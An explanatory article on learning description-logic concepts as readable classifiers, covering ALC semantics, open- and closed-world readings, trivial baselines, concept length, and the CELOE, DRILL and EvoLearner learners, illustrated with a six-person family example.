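# Learned description-logic concepts as transparent classifiers: why they grow long and whether non-experts can understand them

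## How a description-logic concept classifies individuals

Description logics are formal languages for recording knowledge about things and the relations between them. They grew out of Brachman's work on structured inheritance networks in the late 1970s. They are fragments of first-order logic, usually restricted enough that a program can always decide what follows from a set of statements. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which the World Wide Web Consortium recommended as a standard in 2004, is essentially a description logic.

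A description-logic formula, known as a *concept* or *class expression*, denotes a set of individuals. It can therefore serve as a yes-or-no classifier that answers yes for individuals in the set and no for all others. Since the 2000s, researchers have written programs, called concept learners, that find such formulas from examples, typically to predict which molecules cause cancer or what function a protein has. The field calls these classifiers transparent because a person can read the whole formula. How much a reader who is not a logician can learn from it is harder to determine, and any answer has to start from what the formula means.

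### A family of six people

Take a small family. Anna, Ben and Dora are siblings. Anna and her husband Frank have a son, Emil. Dora's husband is Carl.

A description-logic knowledge base stores this in two parts. The ABox holds facts about single individuals: Male(Ben), hasSibling(Ben, Anna), married(Carl, Dora), hasChild(Anna, Emil) and so on, with siblings and spouses entered in both directions. Male and Female are concept names. The relations hasSibling, married and hasChild are *roles*, and a role always links two individuals. The TBox holds general axioms, of which this family needs two:

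- Parent ≡ ∃hasChild.⊤ (a parent is anyone who has a child)
- Male ⊑ ¬Female (nobody male is female)

A reasoner is a program that derives what a knowledge base implies. It uses the first axiom to infer that Anna and Frank are parents, although no fact in the ABox lists them as parents.

Building larger concepts usually starts with the logic ALC, short for "attributive language with complement". Lehmann and Hitzler (2009), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, define each of its constructors as an operation on sets. An interpretation fixes a domain Δ, here the six people, and assigns a subset of Δ to every concept name and a set of pairs from Δ to every role. The constructors then determine the set for every longer formula.

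| Concept | Reading | Set it denotes | Members in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | anything ("top") | Δ | all six |
| ⊥ | nothing ("bottom") | ∅ | nobody |
| Male | male | the set assigned to the name | Ben, Carl, Emil, Frank |
| ¬Male | not male | Δ without Male | Anna, Dora |
| Male ⊓ Parent | male and a parent | intersection | Frank |
| Female ⊔ Parent | female or a parent | union | Anna, Dora, Frank |
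| ∃hasSibling.Parent | has some sibling who is a parent | everyone with at least one hasSibling link into Parent | Ben, Dora |
| ∀hasSibling.Female | has only sisters | everyone with no hasSibling link to anyone outside Female | Ben, Carl, Emil, Frank |

The last row surprises most people because it includes Carl, Emil and Frank, who have no siblings. A condition on "all" of a person's siblings holds trivially when there are none. By coincidence, the members are exactly the men of the family, so no choice of examples from these six people could distinguish "has only sisters" from "male", even though the two formulas mean different things.

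Constructors nest, and one nested concept will come up repeatedly:

Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent))

The concept is easiest to evaluate from the inside out. ∃hasSibling.Parent gives Ben and Dora. ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent gives everyone married to someone in that set, which is only Carl. The union is Ben, Carl and Dora, and the intersection with Male leaves Ben and Carl. These are Emil's uncles, one by blood and one by marriage.

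ALC cannot express counts or numerical values. *EvoLearner* (Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues, 2022), which learns concepts with an evolutionary algorithm, therefore uses ALCQ(D), where Q adds counting and D adds data values. With counting, ≥2 hasSibling.Female denotes the people with at least two sisters, which in this family is only Ben. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2026) combines both additions in a concept for male elephants that weigh at least three tons or have at least two daughters. It also gives a small database in which "at most one child 140 cm or taller" separates two individuals that no concept without data values can separate.

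The smaller logic EL keeps only ⊤, ⊓ and ∃, so it has no "or", "not" or "all". *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sieger, Heindorf and colleagues, 2023) uses ELH, which adds axioms that place one role under another, such as hasDaughter ⊑ hasChild. The small vocabulary makes reasoning efficient but limits what concepts can express. Ben has siblings and no wife, and Carl has a wife and no siblings, so no ∃-formula is true of both. Every EL concept that covers these two uncles also covers Emil and Frank.

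### The learning problem

A concept learner receives a knowledge base K, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative examples. In Lehmann and Hitzler's definition there is also a new name, Target. The task is to find a concept C, itself free of the name Target, such that K together with the axiom Target ≡ C entails Target(a) for every a in E⁺ and for no a in E⁻. The ban on Target inside C excludes circular definitions. Lehmann and Hitzler imposed it mainly for speed, because a program can then test a candidate without first adding it to the knowledge base. In shorter notation:

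K ⊨ C(a) for all a ∈ E⁺, and K ⊭ C(b) for all b ∈ E⁻

A concept C classifies a positive example correctly if the knowledge base entails that the individual belongs to C. It classifies a negative example correctly if the knowledge base does not entail this, even when there is no proof that the individual lies outside C.

In practice a perfect C is often out of reach, as Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, note. Real data contain errors, and the same individual can even turn up among both the positive and the negative examples. Learners therefore look for the concept with the best score. They compute which individuals belong to a candidate, a step known as *retrieval*, and compare the result with the examples. Let P and N be the numbers of positive and negative examples, TP the number of positives that the concept covers, FN the number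 of positives it misses, and FP the number of negatives it covers by mistake. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + N − FP) / (P + N)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), and recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Learning Concept Lengths Accelerates Concept Learning in ALC* (Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues, 2022) states the relaxed learning problem as finding the concept with the highest F1 score.

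Suppose the positive examples are Ben and Carl and the negative examples are the other four. The concept Male covers both uncles but also Emil and Frank, so its accuracy and F1 are both 0.67. Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Parent covers only Ben, which gives a higher accuracy of 0.83 but the same F1. The two measures can therefore rank candidates differently, and a comparison between learners has to use the same one throughout.

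A concept can also score highly without having learned anything. Some description logics have *nominals*. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* defines a nominal as an individual's name used as a concept that denotes only that individual. With nominals, the formula {Ben} ⊔ {Carl} solves the uncle problem perfectly, and a list like this solves every learning problem whose examples do not contradict each other. But if Frank turns out to have a brother, Gus, the nested concept above classifies Gus as an uncle, and the list does not. Heindorf and colleagues mention this "perfect" solution and set it aside because it might not generalise. They print it with "and" between the names, which would denote nobody, so they must mean "or". The *Learning Problem* documentation page for DL-Learner, the software that Lehmann and Hitzler built, warns users who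 learn from positive examples alone against two extremes, the top concept and a list of the examples.

ALC has no nominals, so a concept cannot simply list the positive examples by name, but a union with one detailed description per positive example comes close. Funk and colleagues prove a related result for their richer logic. An algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a concept that fits as many of the given examples as any concept can. However, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, such an algorithm cannot also guarantee good results on unseen individuals from a modest number of examples.

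### What a missing fact means

The ABox lists no child for Dora, so whether she belongs to ¬Parent depends on how we interpret missing information. Under the *open-world* reading, which is standard for description logics, absent information indicates a lack of knowledge, not a negation (Ozaki, 2021, *Learning Description Logic Ontologies*). Dora may have a child whom nobody entered, so neither Parent nor ¬Parent follows for her. Under the *closed-world* reading, whatever the knowledge base does not imply is false, so Dora is childless and belongs to ¬Parent.

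The choice of reading matters wherever a formula contains "not", "all" or "at most". Under the open-world reading, nobody in the family belongs to ∀hasSibling.Female, since anyone might have an unrecorded brother. The concept ¬Male still contains Anna and Dora, because the second TBox axiom excludes women from Male. The uncle concept depends only on recorded facts, so it contains Ben and Carl under either reading.

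Most concept learners make the closed-world assumption. In Kouagou and colleagues' version, an individual counts as a non-member unless the program can infer that it is a member. EvoLearner applies the assumption in two steps. A reasoner first uses the TBox to derive the members of all named concepts and the links between individuals. The program then evaluates each candidate formula by plain set operations on these results, as in the table above. Heindorf and colleagues give three reasons for the choice: the learners they compared against do the same, new users may find it less surprising, and it is much faster, so a program can test many more candidates in the same time.

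The third reason is probably the most important, because a search may require thousands of retrievals. But a gap in the records can determine how an individual is classified. For example, a closed-world classifier that contains ¬Parent treats a woman with no children the same as a woman whose records don't mention children.

### The score of the top concept

The concept ⊤ contains everyone. As a classifier it gets all P positives right and all N negatives wrong, so TP = P, FP = N and FN = 0. Its scores follow without any learning:

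accuracy(⊤) = P / (P + N)  F1(⊤) = 2P / (2P + N)

With equally many positive and negative examples, the accuracy is 0.50 and the F1 is 0.67. An F1 of two thirds looks like a respectable result, and here it costs nothing. Heindorf and colleagues tested EvoLearner on nine data sets and list the example counts for each. Among them, Family asks for the concept of an uncle, Carcinogenesis concerns molecules that cause cancer, and Premier League asks for a description of goalkeepers. The formulas give these baselines:

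| Data set | P | N | Accuracy of ⊤ | F1 of ⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 162 | 136 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Family | 38 | 38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Hepatitis | 206 | 294 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Lymphography | 81 | 67 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Mammographic | 445 | 516 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mutagenesis | 13 | 29 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| NCTRER | 131 | 93 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Premier League | 40 | 41 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Pyrimidine | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

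The figures agree with measured results. Two learners in the comparison start their search at ⊤, where Heindorf and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.65.

A learner with an F1 of 0.70 on Carcinogenesis therefore does no better than a formula that uses none of the chemistry. The same score on Mutagenesis would be a real gain. Where negative examples outnumber positive ones, ⊥, which rejects every individual, is a second trivial baseline for accuracy. Its accuracy is 0.59 on Hepatitis and 0.69 on Mutagenesis, although its F1 is zero on both.

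### Two ways of counting length

Lehmann and Hitzler define the length of a concept as the number of concept names, role names, quantifiers and connectives in it. Brackets do not count. Kouagou and colleagues write the same measure as a recursion:

- length(A) = length(⊤) = length(⊥) = 1, for a concept name A
- length(¬C) = 1 + length(C)
- length(∃r.C) = length(∀r.C) = 2 + length(C)
- length(C ⊓ D) = length(C ⊔ D) = 1 + length(C) + length(D)

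For the uncle concept, Male contributes 1, ⊓ 1, ∃hasSibling.Parent 3, ⊔ 1, and ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent 5. The total is 11, the same figure that Heindorf and colleagues give.

Elsewhere, the same paper defines length as the number of nodes in the formula's tree, where "∃hasSibling" is a single node. It gives Female ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.Brother)) a length of 7, though the formula has 9 symbols. The uncle concept has length 8 by this count. Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2025) also count nodes in *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC*, so ∀r.(A ⊔ B) has size 4 instead of the 5 it would have by counting symbols. In ALC the two counts differ by exactly the number of ∃ and ∀ signs, so the gap widens as formulas chain more roles together. Their 2026 paper defines size differently again, writing numbers in unary notation, so "at least five" adds more to the size than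 "at least two". Lengths from different papers may not be comparable unless the counting rule is known. Here, length means the number of symbols unless the text mentions nodes.

A concept's length also depends on the vocabulary. If the TBox had no name for parents, each Parent in the uncle concept would become ∃hasChild.⊤, and the length would rise from 11 to 15 with no change in meaning.

Lehmann and Hitzler follow Occam's razor and prefer the shorter of two concepts that fit the examples. With few examples, this can select a wrong definition. Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.¬Parent)), "a man who has a sibling or is married to someone without children", also matches exactly Ben and Carl under the closed-world reading, and its length is 10, one less than that of the correct definition. But if Emil got a baby sister, this formula would wrongly classify him as an uncle.

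### In what sense the classifier is transparent

A reader can find that error by reading the formula, without applying it to any individuals. In *ROCES*, Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues call a class expression a white-box model because people can read and interpret it. They describe penguins as birds that can swim, or animals that have wings and cannot fly, and point out that the description also covers ostriches. The formula is the entire classifier, with no additional weights, even if a neural network generated it.

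A reader can also trace a single decision. Carl gets a yes because he is male, his wife is Dora, Dora's sister is Anna, and Anna has a child. The program itself used these four facts from the ABox and one axiom from the TBox. Emil gets a no because the ABox lists no sibling or spouse for him. Under the closed-world assumption, the trace of a no can therefore consist of missing facts.

The formula is a *global explanation*, which accounts for how the classifier treats every individual, while the trace is a *local explanation*, which accounts for one decision about one individual. Heindorf and colleagues argue for global explanations because an expert who sees the whole model can check whether it is plausible and correct it by hand, whereas most attempts to explain neural networks cover only single predictions. Sieger and colleagues object that a global explanation often contains much that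 is irrelevant to the individual being classified. For example, Ben is an uncle because his sister Anna has a child, so the five symbols about marriage are irrelevant to his case.

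## Learning by refining a general concept: CELOE and DRILL

Most concept learners work from the top down. They start at ⊤ and make it more specific until it excludes the negative examples. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick the concept with the best score so far. At the start this is ⊤.
2. Refine it, which means generating a set of modified, usually more specific, concepts.
3. Retrieve the members of each new concept from the knowledge base.
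4. Compare the members with the examples, score each new concept and add it to the candidates.

The program stops when a concept fits well enough or when time runs out.

Lehmann and Hitzler illustrate the procedure with a classic puzzle, finding what one group of toy trains has in common and another lacks. The search first tries ⊤ and Train, which cover everything. It then reaches ∃hasCar.⊤ and refines it to ∃hasCar.Closed, which covers all the positive examples and two negative ones. One more refinement gives ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), "has a car that is closed and short", which solves the problem.

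DL-Learner contains three learners of this kind. OCEL (OWL Class Expression Learner) is the algorithm from Lehmann and Hitzler's article. CELOE (Class Expression Learning for Ontology Engineering), introduced in *Class expression learning for ontology engineering* (2011), puts more weight on short concepts. ELTL (EL Tree Learner) produces only EL concepts. DRILL, a more recent program, keeps the search but replaces the scoring formula with a neural network.

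### What a refinement operator can and cannot do

The rule behind step 2 is a refinement operator. A *downward* operator ρ maps each concept C to a set ρ(C) of concepts that C subsumes. A subsumed concept never covers an individual that the broader concept misses, so if a concept misses too many positive examples, the program can discard it and all the concepts it subsumes. In OCEL the user sets this limit with the noise parameter, the share of examples that the final concept may get wrong.

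Lehmann and Hitzler examine four properties that one would like an operator to have:

- *Complete*: from any concept, repeated refinement can reach every more specific concept, or at least an equivalent one.
- *Proper*: every refinement differs in meaning from the concept it came from.
- *Finite*: every concept has only finitely many refinements.
- *Non-redundant*: no two routes lead to the same concept.

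Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no operator for ALC, or for the logics behind OWL, has all four properties. Even the first three are incompatible. If an operator is finite and proper, ⊤ has finitely many refinements, none equivalent to ⊤, and some number n is greater than the depth of role nesting in every one of them. Consider the concept that contains everyone except people whose longest line of descendants is exactly n generations. Apart from ⊤ and its equivalents, no concept with roles nested less than n deep contains this one. So none of the refinements of ⊤ contains it, and a downward search can never reach it.

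Completeness also conflicts with non-redundancy, under a mild assumption. A designer can have a complete and finite operator, a complete and proper one, or one with every property except completeness. Lehmann and Hitzler chose complete and proper, because an incomplete operator may miss the only solution, while a program can work around infinitely many refinements and redundancy. OCEL generates refinements only up to a length limit, which it raises by one each time it returns to the same concept. It catches duplicates such as Male ⊓ Parent and Parent ⊓ Male by sorting the parts of each formula into a fixed order and checking whether the result is already among the candidates. The check takes about one percent of the runtime.

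With these measures, OCEL will eventually find a solution if one can be expressed in ALC. The proof gives no useful bound on how long this takes.

### Why retrieval is the bottleneck

Step 3 is usually the slowest. A reasoner may have to test every individual in the knowledge base, and a single test in ALC can take exponential time. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues estimate that a simple learning problem needs a few dozen retrievals and a complex one needs thousands.

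Lehmann and Hitzler measured how long reasoning took on a family data set where the target was again the concept of an uncle. DL-Learner took 13.4 seconds with the standard reasoner Pellet and 0.3 seconds with an approximate reasoner, which queries a standard reasoner at the start and then answers from memory, using a form of closed-world reasoning. Reasoning therefore took up nearly all of the original runtime. On Carcinogenesis, which has more than 22,000 individuals, standard reasoners were too slow to use.

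Another way to speed up retrieval is to translate each concept into a database query. *Ontolearn*, a Python library that includes DRILL, does this with the query language SPARQL and can therefore work on a remote database. The translation can change what a formula means. Ngonga's (2023) tutorial slides, *Concept Learning in Description Logics*, translate ∀r.C into a query that requires at least one r-link. For ∀hasSibling.Female in the family of six, that query would return only Ben instead of all four men.

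Kamdem Teyou and colleagues instead store earlier results in a cache. Their program breaks a new concept into parts and combines the stored sets, using intersection for "and", union for "or" and complement for "not". Subsumption further reduces the number of individuals the reasoner has to test. Everyone in Male ⊓ Parent is also in Male, so if the members of Male are in the cache, the reasoner only has to test those. A full subsumption check would take too much computation, so the program relies on three simple rules about the form of concepts, for example that ∃r.C lies within ∃r.⊤. Before the search starts, the program can also fill the cache with the members of A, ¬A and ∃r.A for every concept name A and role r.

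With room for 1,024 concepts, the cache reduced OCEL's average runtime on Carcinogenesis from more than 100 seconds to under 20. CELOE sped up less: on Vicodi, a knowledge base with 33,000 individuals, its runtime fell from about 135 seconds to about 100. EvoLearner did not speed up, because it evaluates most of its concepts only once. An ordinary cache that ignores the structure of formulas hardly helped any learner and sometimes slowed it down. The largest speedup among the learner runtimes reported in the paper's text is roughly fivefold, far below the savings of up to three orders of magnitude claimed in its introduction.

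Taking complements also settles a question of meaning: the learner gets a closed-world "not" even when the reasoner underneath makes the open-world assumption.

### How CELOE scores a refinement

When the program refines a concept C to C′, CELOE gives the new concept the score

score(C′) = Q(C′) + λ · (Q(C′) − Q(C)) − β · |C′|

Here Q is a measure of quality such as F1, and |C′| is the length of the new concept. The middle term raises the score of a refinement that improves on its parent, and the last term lowers the score by a fixed amount for every symbol. According to Ngonga's slides, CELOE's quality measure is a weighted average of recall and the square root of the share of the concept's members that are positive examples. The examples below use F1 for simplicity.

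Sources differ on the weights. Ngonga gives λ = 0.3 and β = 0.05 as typical for CELOE. Lehmann and Hitzler's defaults for OCEL are λ = 0.5 and β = 0.02, although OCEL applies β to the length limit the search has reached at a concept rather than to the concept's own length. In both cases λ is larger than β. But Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2023) state the condition β > λ ≥ 0 in *Neuro-Symbolic Class Expression Learning*, the paper that introduces DRILL. With λ at 0.3, each symbol would then lower the score by more than 0.3, and even a perfect concept of five symbols would score below zero. The condition is probably a slip, unless they set λ close to zero.

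To see the formula at work, take the family of six again, with Ben and Carl as the positive examples. Suppose that the user has switched off "not" and "all", which DL-Learner allows, and that the search has reached Male, with an F1 of 0.67. Lehmann and Hitzler's operator can produce both of these refinements in one step:

| Refinement of Male | Members | F1 | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
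| Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.⊤ | Ben | 0.67 | 5 | 0.67 + 0.3 · 0 − 0.05 · 5 = 0.42 |
| Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.⊤)) | Ben, Carl, Frank | 0.80 | 9 | 0.80 + 0.3 · 0.13 − 0.05 · 9 = 0.39 |

The search first expands the shorter concept, "man with a sibling". Carl has no siblings, so no downward refinement of this concept can cover him, and their F1 cannot rise above 0.67.

The longer concept is two refinements away from a perfect fit. The first turns ∃married.⊤ into ∃married.∃hasSibling.⊤. The second replaces the new ⊤ with Parent, which excludes Frank because neither of his wife's siblings has children. But after the first refinement, the length is 11 and the F1 is still 0.80, so the score drops to 0.25 before it recovers.

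Demir and Ngonga Ngomo call such heuristics *myopic* because a concept's score doesn't reflect how good its refinements could be. The longer concept stays among the candidates, so the search will return to it if given enough time. The delay is trivial in a family of six, but with hundreds of names in the knowledge base and a time limit of a few seconds, the search may end before then.

### How DRILL looks further ahead

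DRILL treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off over a whole sequence of steps. Each move from a concept to a refinement earns a reward, and the value of a move is the discounted sum of this reward and those that follow:

G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …  with 0 ≤ γ < 1

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, as in a myopic heuristic. DRILL's reward is the CELOE score, except that a concept with an F1 of 1 receives a fixed maximum.

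This can reverse the ranking of the two refinements in the table. If, for illustration, γ is 0.9 and the maximum reward is 1, the rewards starting from the longer concept are 0.39, 0.25 and 1 over three steps, for a discounted total of 0.39 + 0.9 · 0.25 + 0.81 · 1, or about 1.4. For the shorter concept and its downward refinements, the reward is at most 0.42 at each of the three steps, for a discounted total of at most about 1.1.

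During a real search these later rewards are still unknown, so a neural network has to estimate them. It works with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model has computed for every individual from its links in the knowledge base. DRILL retrieves the members of a concept and averages their embeddings. The network receives four such averages: for the current concept s, the proposed refinement s′, the positive examples e⁺ and the negative examples e⁻. It passes them through a convolutional layer and two linear transformations, and outputs one number, Q(s, s′, e⁺, e⁻), the estimated value of moving from s to s′. (This Q is not the quality measure in CELOE's formula.)

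The network does not receive the formula as input. In the family of six, Male and ∀hasSibling.Female have the same members, so the network cannot tell them apart, although the first has one symbol and the second has three. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo write that DRILL learns to favour short concepts without computing their length, because the rewards in training include the length penalty. With this input, the network can only learn the preference indirectly, by learning that certain sets of members tend to have short descriptions.

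Training adjusts the network's weights Θ to minimise the average of

(r + γ · max Q(s′, x, e⁺, e⁻; Θ⁻) − Q(s, s′, e⁺, e⁻; Θ))²

where the maximum runs over all refinements x of s′. The estimated value of a move should equal its reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. Θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the program updates only every few steps. Standard deep Q-learning assigns values to a fixed set of actions, such as the buttons in a video game. Every concept has different refinements, so DRILL assigns values to pairs of states instead.

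DRILL has its own refinement operator, which orders concepts by length rather than by subsumption. From a concept C it produces ¬C, ∃r.C, ∀r.C, C ⊓ ⊤, C ⊔ ⊤ and C itself. It also refines the parts of C in the same way and can replace ⊤ with any concept name. In Lehmann and Hitzler's terms, the operator is finite but not proper, since C ⊓ ⊤ means the same as C. A refinement can also make a concept broader. From "man with a sibling", DRILL can add "⊔ ⊤" and later turn this ⊤ into a description of Carl, which gets it out of the dead end in the example. Adding "⊔ ⊤" lowers the score at first, so a myopic heuristic would give this step a low priority.

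The training problems come from the knowledge base. The program takes random walks from ⊤ and keeps every concept of up to five symbols that has at least one member. The concept's members become positive examples and all other individuals become negative ones. The program then discards examples at random from the larger set until both sets are the same size. Nobody has to label anything, but the network trains only on very short concepts. The uncle definition, with 11 symbols, is more than twice as long as any of them.

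### What the experiments measured

Demir and Ngonga Ngomo compared DRILL with CELOE, OCEL and ELTL on 390 learning problems from four data sets: Family, Carcinogenesis, Mutagenesis and Biopax. Twenty of the problems come with DL-Learner, and the program generated the other 370. Each learner had three seconds per problem and stopped early if it reached an F1 of 1. The average runtimes in seconds were:

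| Problems | Number | DRILL | CELOE | OCEL | ELTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, supplied | 18 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Carcinogenesis, supplied | 1 | 3.3 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| Mutagenesis, supplied | 1 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Family, generated | 74 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Carcinogenesis, generated | 100 | 2.2 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 19.1 |
| Mutagenesis, generated | 100 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
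| Biopax, generated | 96 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

The paper's main result is that DRILL is at least 2.7 times faster than the others "on all learning problems". This is true of the averages but not of every problem. For the target Aunt, ELTL took 2.8 seconds and DRILL took 3.3.

Not all of the difference comes from a better-guided search. DL-Learner does not check elapsed time while it generates refinements, so its learners ran far past the three-second limit. Even when the answer was a single existing name, CELOE took about three seconds and DRILL 0.2, so much of CELOE's time on Family was probably fixed overhead. The number of concepts each learner explored is a fairer measure of guidance. Ngonga reports averages of about 10 for DRILL, 34 for CELOE and 2,272 for OCEL on 114 problems from Family and Biopax, with a very wide spread between problems.

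Demir and Ngonga Ngomo also ran DRILL with CELOE's refinement operator instead of its own. On the generated Carcinogenesis problems, this raised the average runtime from 2.2 to 12.8 seconds and lowered the F1 from 1.00 to 0.93. CELOE itself took 17.3 seconds. On this data set, DRILL's speed advantage over CELOE seems to come more from its new operator than from its neural network.

As for the quality of the concepts, all four learners score close to 1 on the generated problems. These resemble DRILL's training problems, and a perfect answer exists for each by construction. The 18 supplied Family problems are less informative than they look, because for 12 of them the knowledge base already has a name for the target, such as Brother or Grandmother. DRILL found a single-symbol answer with an F1 of 1 for each of these 12. The learners differ on the remaining targets, four of which appear here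 with the length and accuracy of each learner's concept:

| Target | DRILL | CELOE | OCEL | ELTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 6 symbols, 0.79 | 6 symbols, 0.79 | 16 symbols, 1.00 | 1 symbol, 0.76 |
| Cousin | 4 symbols, 0.65 | 5 symbols, 0.74 | 21 symbols, 1.00 | 1 symbol, 0.50 |
| Uncle | 5 symbols, 0.89 | 5 symbols, 0.89 | no solution | 1 symbol, 0.87 |
| Great-grandfather | 1 symbol, 0.94 | 5 symbols, 1.00 | 5 symbols, 1.00 | 7 symbols, 1.00 |

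DRILL's F1 is 0.83 on Aunt and 0.73 on Cousin. OCEL found fully accurate concepts for both, but they were 10 and 17 symbols longer and took about three more seconds to find.

For Uncle, DRILL returned Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.⊤, "a man who has a sibling". This formula is easy to understand and has a high F1 of 0.90, but it would mislead someone who took it as an account of what an uncle is. It leaves out uncles by marriage who have no siblings, and it includes men whose siblings are childless. The second half of the formula also adds little, since Male alone already had an F1 of 0.88 in the published trace of the search. (The trace also gives ⊤ an accuracy of 0.67, which must be a mistake for 0.50.)

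On the chemical data none of the learners got far. For the supplied Carcinogenesis problem, DRILL, CELOE and ELTL all reached an F1 of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.56 or 0.57. With the example counts that Heindorf and colleagues list, ⊤ scores 0.70 and 0.54. On Mutagenesis the same three learners had an F1 of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.54, which is exactly what ⊤ scores when 54 percent of the examples are positive. (The examples must differ from those in Heindorf and colleagues' version, where ⊤ scores much lower.)

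Demir and Ngonga Ngomo tested DRILL on ten positive and ten negative examples drawn at random, so there was nothing to learn. It still reached an F1 of 0.71 on Carcinogenesis and 0.77 on Family. Twenty examples are easier to fit by chance than three hundred, but an F1 of around 0.7 is weak evidence that a learner has found anything.

### When to use such a learner, and how to tell that it stopped too early

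Refinement search suits problems where the knowledge base has good names for the relevant ideas, so a short formula can express the target. CELOE needs no training and is a reasonable choice for a single problem. DRILL first needs embeddings and a training phase, which is worthwhile when there are many problems on the same knowledge base. Both can also show the sequence of concepts that led to the answer.

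It is an open theoretical question whether these learners generalise reliably. In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) study a simplified learner that combines a natural downward operator with breadth-first search. They prove that no polynomial number of examples is enough to guarantee good results on unseen individuals. A variant forced to prefer small concepts does have such a guarantee. Real systems use more complicated heuristics, so neither result applies to them directly. Their own program, SPELL, offers the guarantee for targets that EL can express. It tries all concepts of size 1, then size 2 and so on, using a solver for logical constraints, and it was almost always faster than ELTL. Both programs generalised well in the first experiments, even from very small samples.

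The clearest sign that a search ended too early is a score close to that of ⊤. Another is a run that reached its time limit with an F1 below 1, as with DRILL on Aunt, Cousin and Uncle. CELOE's settings in Ontolearn include separate limits on runtime, iterations and the number of concepts tested, so a user can check which one ended the search, raise it and run the search again. If the new concept does better on unseen examples, the first run was too short.

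In Lehmann and Hitzler's experiments on Carcinogenesis, searching beyond the first few seconds barely improved accuracy. They varied the noise parameter, which also determines when OCEL stops, and measured accuracy on held-out examples. At a noise level of 38 percent, the search took 1.5 seconds and found concepts of 7 symbols with 65.9 percent accuracy. At 32 percent, it took 160 seconds and reached 67.4 percent accuracy. At 28 percent, it took over 50 minutes and reached 66.5 percent.

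These figures also suggest that lack of time was not the main obstacle for the learners that scored 0.56 on the same task. Lehmann and Hitzler had enabled counting and data values, including the result of a standard laboratory test on each compound, whereas DRILL searched only ALC. When a longer run doesn't help, the language may not be expressive enough to describe the target concept.

A perfect score can also end a search too soon, because the program stops at the first concept that fits. In the family of six, the two refinements described earlier lead to Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)), which matches exactly Ben and Carl. The search would therefore stop one replacement short of the correct definition, with a formula that counts every man with a sibling as an uncle. Lehmann and Hitzler saw this happen when DL-Learner was learning to recognise a straight in poker.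 In one of five test rounds, it stopped at a shorter concept that fitted all the training examples, and average accuracy on unseen hands fell from 100 to 96.2 percent.

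## Learning by evolution and by neural generation: EvoLearner and NCES

A search that starts at ⊤ builds its candidates from the vocabulary of the knowledge base and uses the examples only to score them. On a large knowledge base, much of this search is wasted. Heindorf and colleagues point to DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, in which a person can have over 100 properties. A refinement operator tries all of them, including handedness and hip size, although the data rarely include either.

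EvoLearner instead starts from recorded facts about the positive examples. NCES (neural class expression synthesis) replaces the search with a neural network, trained beforehand on one knowledge base, that takes the examples as input and outputs a formula.

### EvoLearner's first population

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and lets the better ones reproduce with random changes. EvoLearner's candidates are 800 concepts, each stored as a tree. The inner nodes are operators such as ⊓ or ∃married, and the leaves are concept names, numbers or truth values. This makes it easy to cut a piece out of one concept and insert it into another.

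Each concept in the first population comes from a *biased* random walk through the facts, meaning that the walk is more likely to follow some links than others:

1. Pick a positive example at random, then one of the concept names it belongs to. Names that are common among the positive examples have a higher chance.
2. Follow up to two facts from the example to other individuals, with different roles where possible, and turn each into an ∃-restriction. Join them with "and" or "or", with equal probability.
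3. At each individual reached, follow one more fact with a probability of one half. Then close the restriction with a concept name of the last individual, or with ⊤ if it has none.

In the paper's own example, the target is again the concept of an uncle. The walk starts at a man called Person 1 and picks the name Male. It follows one fact to his wife and another to his child, which gives Male ⊓ (∃married.… ⊓ ∃hasChild.…). Step 3 extends the first restriction to a sibling of the wife who is a parent, and closes the second with the name Child:

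Male ⊓ ((∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊓ (∃hasChild.Child))

The marriage part belongs to the correct definition, but the other part is irrelevant because an uncle need not have children. Including it does no harm, since the first population only has to contain useful pieces.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

Each generation consists of three passes over the population:

- *Selection*: the program draws seven concepts at random and copies the fittest. It holds 800 of these tournaments, so the population keeps its size.
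- *Crossover*: the program goes through the concepts in pairs. With a probability of 90 percent, it picks a random node in each of the two trees and swaps everything below.
- *Mutation*: with a probability of 10 percent, the program replaces a random node of a concept with a small random tree.

The program stops after 200 generations or at a time limit.

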